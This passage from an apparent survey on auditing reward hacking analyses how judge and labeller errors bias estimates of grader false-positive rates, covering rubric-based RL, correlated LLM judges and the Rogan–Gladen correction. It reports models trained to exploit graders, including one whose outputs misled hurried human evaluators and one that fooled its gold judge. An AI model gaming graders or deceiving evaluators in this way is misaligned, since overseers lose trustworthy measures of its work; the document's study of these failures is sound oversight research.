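The paper attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but its control run doesn't support that. In that run, which used shortened passages with the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Changing the model, the prompts or both was therefore enough to stop the fall. Restoring the text explains the large gain in accuracy.

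The reanalysis didn't cover the task-specific grader, which also lacked the passage, or rerun the programming experiment. That experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. These limits may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check, but Chandna and colleagues thought they were unlikely to explain most of the effect.

The original team replied that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific grader on purpose, to imitate supervisors without time to check a long document. They still regard the deception as unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended. However, their paper had said the behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and according to Chandna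 and colleagues it didn't mention that the passages were shortened or that the grader was not given the text.

The passage experiment is therefore poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. Its human measurements, which Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat, are still informative about labellers. The evaluators had the full passage, which the grader lacked, but with only three minutes to use it, they missed more of the errors in outputs from a model trained against that grader.

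Nobody knows whether b would also rise in the corrected experiment. The trained model gave fewer wrong answers, but people might find the remaining ones more convincing. Finding out would require a new human study.

### Three judges and one rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked the grader during training with a panel of strong language models, which can examine responses more carefully than a hurried evaluator. Each training question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the drug's main side effect". The grader decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met.

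Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the model's responses to 300 test questions in each field. They then took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share all three judges rejected.

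| Training grader | Field | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These figures are the shares of acceptances that were false for individual criteria, not values of f*. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with a majority vote of the panel before training, and report "false-positive rates" of 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science for the weak grader. Gupta and Joshi repeat these rates. But each rate adds up to 100% with the corresponding rates of false negatives and agreements, so it is a share of all judgements rather than of the criteria the panel rejected. If the panel had rejected 70% of the criteria, f* would be about 15% in medicine and 28% in science.

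Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if all three judges reject it. The rates are lower bounds if the judges rarely make the same false rejection. If all three rejected the same 20% of the criteria that a response had met, even a perfect grader would appear to have a false share of 20%, which is within or close to the strong grader's range in both fields.

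A joint false-rejection rate that high is possible. On a separate set of responses labelled by human experts, the panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79.4% to 81.3%. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for passes and fails. If passes and fails are equally common and equally often mislabelled, a score of 80% means about one label in five is wrong.) The strong training grader did as well as the panel members, scoring 80.2% in medicine and 80.1% in science, so when it disagrees with the panel, there is no strong reason to think the panel is right.

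Requiring all three judges to agree barely helped, since their unanimous verdicts scored 80.5% and 80.3%. In the comparison before training, each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The two comparisons use different data and measures, but the judges seem to agree with one another much more than with human experts. The experts' mistakes may explain part of the difference, because human graders also disagree at about this rate.

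The weak grader's results are harder to dismiss because the same panel rejected far fewer of the strong grader's credits. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, another benchmark, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader showed no such decline. However, the HealthBench grader was GPT-4.1, another language model working from a rubric.

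Besides being the same type of evaluator, the panel and the training graders received the same instructions and rubrics, and both training graders and GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI. The panel caught about seven times as many errors by the weak grader as by the other, but the two graders made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for claims the response had only implied, or for discussing the right general topic. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in checking rubrics rather than in a particular model. If so, the panel members probably make some of these errors too, and any that all three share with the grader are missing from the study's count.

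In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel of three models preferred the original on 78.4%. It found the trained model's responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Gold labels based on the rubric would not have shown this decline, whichever models applied the rubric.

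*Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly defends comparing a training judge with a stronger judge from another model family. It tracks the gap between their scores, on the argument that a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap grow or shrink. But the effect of a shared weakness can grow during training. If the model learns to exploit it, both scores rise together and the gap stays small. This seems to have happened in one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, where a model trained against judges that reasoned before scoring produced outputs that also fooled the gold judge.

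The expert comparison doesn't give a and b separately or distinguish criteria the grader credited from those it didn't. It also used responses from GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against either grader. The panel's miss rate is therefore unknown for the outputs that matter most, those the grader has rewarded.

### How nine judges become two votes

Adding judges helps less than you might expect from their number. Gupta and Joshi cite *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which found that nine leading models used as judges carry about two effective votes. Kohli tested models from seven families on 1,000 items. Each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people.

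For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. The more the errors of k judges are correlated, the less averaging their votes reduces the noise. If ρ is the average correlation, k judges reduce it only as much as this number of independent judges:

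n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Three judges with the same average correlation would count as about 1.7, and adding more judges could never raise the count above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The number describes how noisy the average is, so it doesn't mean seven of the nine judges could be dropped without changing the verdicts. In the raw counts, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

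Some of these items are ambiguous, and the majority of annotators isn't always right. But the result was similar on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance. There, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges, and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors on the sentence task more correlated.

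The evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different companies reduces shared errors. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. *SynthAVE* (2026), which applies the same formula to 21 judge configurations labelling product data, found a clearer difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The 21 configurations counted as about 2.6 votes, but the panel still outperformed each of its members.

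*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight models used as judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces the correlation somewhat, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

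In the constructed audit of 10,000 outputs, requiring two labellers to agree on "invalid" would cut f* to 8.6% if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.391, both labellers would wrongly reject the same 0.8% of valid outputs, and f* would be 46%.

The same correlation between a gold judge and a grader would affect missed hacks. Suppose the grader accepts 5% of hacks and the gold judge also misses 5%. Out of 100 hacks, the grader accepts five, and the gold judge misses about two of those five (42%) and about three of the other 95 (3%). If the judge never marked a valid output invalid, f* would be 3.0%, even though only 5% of the judge's labels on hacks were wrong.

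Both examples use a correlation measured on tasks that aren't audits. Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the sentence items, and rarer errors may be more or less correlated. None of these three papers measures a or b for hacked outputs, so they support the concern about shared errors, but an auditor can't get a correction factor from them.

### Misses on accepted and rejected outputs

None of these studies reports missed hacks separately for outputs that the grader accepted and outputs that it rejected, and Gupta and Joshi's survey doesn't describe a study that does. The seven hacked solutions in *EvilGenie* give a rate only for accepted hacks.

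Wen and colleagues' programming experiment provides indirect evidence that the two rates differ. The evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the two-test grader's verdicts but only at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the evaluators' errors had been independent of the grader's verdict, given the truth, the first correlation would equal the second multiplied by the correlation between the grader and the truth, so it could be at most 0.49.

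The grader's two tests were part of the full suite, so every correct program passed them and the grader accepted it. Unless the gap between 0.59 and 0.49 is sampling noise, the evaluators must have approved wrong programs more often when the grader had accepted them.

The correlations don't show how large the difference was. Wen and colleagues also designed this grader to copy the evaluators' habits, so the overlap is probably greater than it would be with an unrelated grader. Their data could show the size of the difference, at least for these evaluators. Each program the evaluators checked has a human verdict, and running the two tests and the full suite on it would give the other two results needed to calculate both missed-hack rates.

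## Subtracting the label error when the target is rare

An auditor who can't remove the label errors can estimate how many there are and subtract them. This short calculation recovers the true false-positive rate f if the error rates are known exactly and the sample is large enough. When hacks are rare, however, a tiny mistake in the assumed false-invalid rate a can make the estimate of f badly wrong.

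### From a corrected share to a corrected f

The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). That paper showed that the fraction of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the fraction who have the disease, and gave the adjustment. In an audit's terms it is

estimated hack share = (share labelled invalid − a) / (1 − a − b)

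The numerator removes a fraction a of all outputs, as if every output were valid. The denominator corrects for that simplification and for the hacks that the labeller missed. In the constructed audit of 10,000 outputs, the labeller marked 2.96% invalid, with a = b = 2%. The estimate is 0.96% / 0.96, which is the true hack share of 1%. (METR's division by 68% is the same correction applied to the share of valid patches, with b set to zero.)

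*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had found 208 of 221 infections and given one false alarm among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% with no false alarms and −1% with two.

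To estimate f, the auditor applies the same correction to the accepted outputs and to the whole sample. The grader accepted 9,410 outputs, of which 193 were labelled invalid. Subtracting 2% of 9,410 from 193 leaves 4.8, and dividing by 0.96 gives 5 accepted hacks. In the whole sample of 10,000, 296 outputs were labelled invalid. Subtracting 2% of 10,000 from 296 leaves 96, and dividing by 0.96 gives 100 hacks. The estimate of f is therefore 5/100, or 5%.

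Both steps divide by 1 − a − b, so that term cancels:

f = (Y − a·A) / (L − a·N)

Here Y is the number of outputs both accepted and labelled invalid, A is the number accepted, L is the number labelled invalid, and N is the sample size. The auditor doesn't need to know the missed-hack rate b if the labeller misses accepted and rejected hacks equally often.

Medical researchers have long used an equivalent formula. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) credits it to Staquet and colleagues and applies it to a simulated test with a true sensitivity of 80%, scored against a reference that was right 90% of the time. The correction worked well when the errors of the test and the reference were independent and the disease was neither very rare nor very common. But when fewer than 10% of patients had the disease,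 it could give sensitivities below 0% or above 100%, and at a prevalence of 1% the average estimate was about five trillion.

### A tenth of a percentage point

The estimate can become that large because the denominator, L − a·N, is a small difference between two larger numbers. The table shows the auditor's estimate of f in three versions of the constructed audit. The true values are f = 5% and a = 2% throughout, and only the auditor's assumed value of a changes.

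| Assumed a | Estimated f, 1% hacks | 10% hacks | 50% hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 65% | 19% | 6.8% |
| 1.0% | 50% | 13% | 5.9% |
| 1.9% | 13% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 2.0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2.1% | −5% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 2.5% | −92% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 3.0% | 2,230% | −4.4% | 4.0% |

When 1% of outputs are hacks, an error of 0.1 percentage points in *a* moves the estimate of *f* by about nine points. Subtracting too little leaves some mislabelled valid outputs counted as accepted hacks, and subtracting too much soon removes more accepted hacks than the audit contains. The estimate of *f* is therefore negative when the assumed *a* is between 2.05% and 2.96%. Above 2.96%, the denominator is negative too, so the estimate becomes positive again but is far above 100%.

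At least a negative rate is obviously wrong. An auditor who assumed 1.9% would get 13%, which looks like a perfectly reasonable false-positive rate.

Measuring *a* to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence would require the labeller to judge about 75,000 known-good items, over seven times the number of outputs in the audit. Even then, the interval for *f* would run from −5% to 13%. Measuring *f* to within one percentage point would take about 6.5 million items. If the labeller's mistakes cluster by task, as in Zhang's audit of MBPP programs, the auditor would need even more.

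Even with an exact value of a, the estimate of f would be unreliable, because the number of label errors varies by chance from sample to sample. The labeller makes an average of 188 false-invalid errors among the accepted valid outputs, with a standard deviation of about 14. The numerator of the formula is only 4.8, so more than a third of such audits would give a negative estimate of f. The standard error of the estimate is about 14 points, and reducing it to one point would require an audit of almost 1.9 million outputs.

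In a real survey, a large validation sample and a much more accurate test made the corrected estimate useful. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 4,799 blood donors in Melbourne in late 2020, of whom 77 (1.6%) tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. The test had also given three positive results on 800 blood samples collected before the pandemic, so its false-alarm rate was about 0.4%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is 1.3%. Allowing for chance in those three results gives a range of about 0.5% to 1.6%, which is wide but still useful. The false-alarm rate was less than a quarter of the positive rate, compared with two thirds in the constructed audit.

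Kuh and colleagues' own analysis used a Bayesian model, which treats the test's error rates as uncertain and can't produce a negative prevalence. But the estimated prevalence fell towards zero as they added variables such as postcode and age. Adjusting for the city's population couldn't explain the fall, because the model also underestimated the share of positive tests in the sample itself. They traced the problem to vague starting assumptions about the variables' effects, which altered the model's estimate of the test's specificity.

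### When the correction is small or safe

The correction is much easier when the target is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in "skills", add-on packages that give AI agents new abilities. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills. On a validation set of 200, it wrongly flagged 8 of 137 safe skills and missed 11 of 63 vulnerable ones. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, and the corrected share is 26.5%. If the false-alarm rate were one percentage point higher, the corrected share would fall only to about 25.5%.

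The same judge's results can need almost no correction for one comparison and a large correction for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar criticisms. The model correctly labelled 87.1% of similar pairs and 96.8% of dissimilar ones. Pairs of AI reviewers had a raw similarity rate of around 20%, and correcting for the model's errors changed it by less than a percentage point. For pairs that included a human, the raw rates were about 5% to 8%, and the same correction reduces a raw 5% to about 2%.

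Correcting the estimate of f for a medical test can also work when enough patients have the disease. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed a study of 261 people with HIV that compared a cell-sample test for precancerous lesions with biopsy. About 27% had lesions. Assuming the biopsy has a specificity of 91% raises the test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%. Assuming 90% gives a sensitivity of 94%, and assuming 92% gives 85%. But assuming 88% gives an impossible 106%, so even here the auditor needs a reasonably good estimate of the biopsy's specificity.

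*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, warns that the corrected count "becomes meaningless" at a prevalence near one in a thousand. It therefore corrects only a subset of reports, the "hits", in which the apparent prevalence is about a thousand times higher.

An auditor could do the same with outputs that a detector has flagged as possible hacks. In the flagged set from the constructed audit, with 80 hacks and 99 valid outputs, assuming an a of 1.9% instead of 2.0% raises the estimated f only from 5.0% to 5.1%. But the known-good items must also come from flagged outputs. If the labeller's false-invalid rate on those suspicious-looking outputs were 20%, subtracting 2% would give an estimated f of 22%.

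### Policy violations on Pinterest

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, face the same problem every day. They estimate the share of views on Pinterest that go to posts violating a given policy, using a language model to label a sample of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day. If h is the true share, a the model's false-alarm rate and b its miss rate, the measured share is (1 − b)·h + a·(1 − h), as in the constructed audit. Subtracting h and dividing by h gives the relative error:

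relative error = a/h − (a + b)

The false-alarm rate is divided by h because the number of real violations falls with h while the number of false alarms barely changes, as with rare hacks. The number of missed violations also falls with h, so misses can lower the measured share by at most the miss rate, as a proportion of the true share. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10% make the measured share 90% too high.

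For this reason, Dobi and colleagues tune their prompts mainly to reduce false alarms and distrust a sudden rise in the measured share until experts have checked it. They normally report the uncorrected share, but switch to the Rogan–Gladen estimate when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In the constructed audit, the false-alarm rate is far above that threshold.

Their comparison of labellers also suggests that people find it hard to achieve a very low false-alarm rate. On expert-checked test sets for two policies, a majority vote of three human reviewers had a false-alarm rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's for one policy and 1.3 points lower for the other. The single reviewers must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% and 1.3% of acceptable posts. Those sets may contain more borderline posts than ordinary traffic, but both figures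 are more than ten times 0.1%, a false-alarm rate that is already troublesome when prevalence is 0.1%.

Dobi and colleagues sample popular and risky-looking posts more often, then weight each post to restore its true share of views. If the model makes more mistakes on popular posts, a validation set assembled without those weights will give the wrong false-alarm rate, because the relevant rate is weighted by views.

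Suppose a tenth of acceptable posts receive half of the views, and the model's false-alarm rate is 0.5% on those posts and 0.1% on the rest. The average rate is 0.14% across posts but 0.30% across views. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the model misses 10% of them, correcting with the 0.14% rate gives an estimated share of 0.28%, nearly three times the true share. Dobi and colleagues avoid this error by drawing the validation posts from the same weighted sample. An auditor who oversamples suspicious outputs would need to choose and weight known-good items in the same way.

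The actual prevalence for each policy is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the correction would change the reported figures.

### Film titles and toy titles

The correction fails on the data Ravikumar published from his audit of recommended titles. A language-model judge estimated that, for each of four language models, between 0.6% and 2.7% of the films recommended didn't exist in the MovieLens catalogue. After correction, three of the four rates were below zero.

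Ravikumar attributes the negative numbers to the judge's specificity for films (its ability to recognise nonexistent titles), which was estimated from only three human labels. Three is too few, but his published error rates point to a different cause. They imply that people had checked 43 film titles, 40 real and three nonexistent. The judge got all three nonexistent titles right and wrongly rejected one of the 40 real ones. Its estimated false-alarm rate was therefore 2.5%, higher than the measured rate for three of the models.

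| Model | Measured share of nonexistent films | After subtracting a 2.5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.6% | −1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | −1.3% |
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | −0.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% | 0.2% |

If the judge had been right about that one film, the correction would have left all four measured rates unchanged. The three labels are compatible with a judge that misses up to 63% of nonexistent titles. A higher miss rate would move the corrected figures further from zero, but it couldn't change their sign unless the judge were no better than chance.

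The judge was wrong on 22% of the titles that people had checked for toys sold by Amazon, compared with 2% for films. Yet the correction gave usable results for toys, changing a measured range of 49.3% to 61.0% into one of 44.4% to 65.4%. About half of the recommended toys didn't exist, so plenty of true cases remained after the subtraction, even with a false-alarm rate of around 24%. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as his main results for every catalogue.

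### Who checks the human labels

Researchers studying language-model judges have recently used these formulas, but they usually assume the human labels are right and correct for the judge's errors. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start from the share of answers that a judge accepts. They estimate the judge's error rates on a smaller set that people have also labelled, then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. They explicitly treat human evaluation as the ground truth.

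In a grader audit, that assumption would carry the labeller's mistakes into the correction. If the constructed audit served as the human-labelled set, the formula would use 65% as the grader's false-positive rate instead of 5%. It would then return a hack share of 2.96%, the same share the labeller reported and about three times the true share.

Lee and colleagues also cut off their confidence intervals at 0% and 100%. This is sensible when reporting a share, but cutting off the estimate itself could hide a failed correction. In the constructed audit with an assumed a of 2.1%, an estimated f of −5% would become 0%, which a developer could take as evidence of a perfect grader.

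Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare this correction with prediction-powered inference (PPI) in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. PPI takes the judge's average verdict on a large sample and subtracts the average difference between the judge's verdicts and human labels on a smaller one. They prove that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, but they too treat the human labels as correct.

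Rogan–Gladen and PPI can both be less precise than ignoring the original labels. Suppose a perfect second reviewer relabels a random 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs in the constructed audit. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, the standard error of the estimated hack share is about 0.50 percentage points with Rogan–Gladen and 0.48 with PPI, but 0.31 if the auditor just counts the hacks among the 1,000. PPI++, a version of PPI that chooses how much weight to give the original labels, reduces it to about 0.27. The original labels contain some information about which outputs are hacked, but when their errors outnumber the hacks, using them at full weight adds more noise than information.

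Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, extend the correction to mistakes by the human labellers. Their main analysis assumes that people are right, but an appendix gives human labellers their own rates for accepting correct and incorrect answers. If human and judge errors are independent given the truth, the two observed quantities are

accepted and labelled valid = (1 − a)·t·(1 − h) + b·f·h

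accepted and labelled invalid = a·t·(1 − h) + (1 − b)·f·h

An auditor who knows a and b can solve these two equations for t(1 − h), the share of outputs that are valid and accepted, and f·h, the share that are hacked and accepted. Dividing f·h by the corrected hack share gives f, the same result as the formula used for the constructed audit.

Choi and colleagues point out that auditing more outputs can't remove uncertainty about the human error rates, and that the true accuracy generally can't be determined from one label per output when those rates are unknown. Their experiments use multiple-choice questions with answer keys, so they don't test the extension on real human mistakes. The experiments do show that, even with perfect labels, calibrating a judge often takes more human labels than checking the model's answers directly. On MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, calibration would need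 fewer labels for only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with a judge. On a set of questions with images, it wouldn't need fewer for any pairing.

Borrowing an error rate from another audit is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a calibration for a new model assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' outputs. Human error rates vary too. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, which applies Rogan–Gladen to people reviewing alarms from industrial machinery, assumes false-positive rates of 5% to 10% for groups of easy cases and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard ones. In a blind test on the hardest cases, the rate was 57.9%. A range for each group reflects this variation better than a single number, but in an audit where 1% of cases are hacks, a range even one point wide would leave f undetermined.

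### A correct a and a wrong f

All of these corrections for f assume that label errors are independent of the grader's verdict. Suppose the labeller in the constructed audit has a random false-invalid rate of exactly 2%, and the auditor knows it, but the labeller misses 80% of the hacks the grader accepted and 2% of those it rejected. The numerator is then 189.1 − 188.2 = 0.9 and the denominator is 292.1 − 200 = 92.1, so the corrected f is 1.0%, a fifth of the true rate. Nothing about the result looks wrong, and measuring a on more known-good items would not change the estimate.

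In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the correction likewise failed once the two tests' errors were clearly correlated. When error rates differ between groups, Edwards and colleagues correct each group with its own rates. Here the auditor would divide the 0.9 by 1 − 0.02 − 0.80, which gives the right answer of five accepted hacks. But the missed-hack rate no longer cancels, and the result depends heavily on it. Assuming that the labeller missed 70% of accepted hacks gives an estimate of 3.3% for f, while assuming 90% gives 10.6%.
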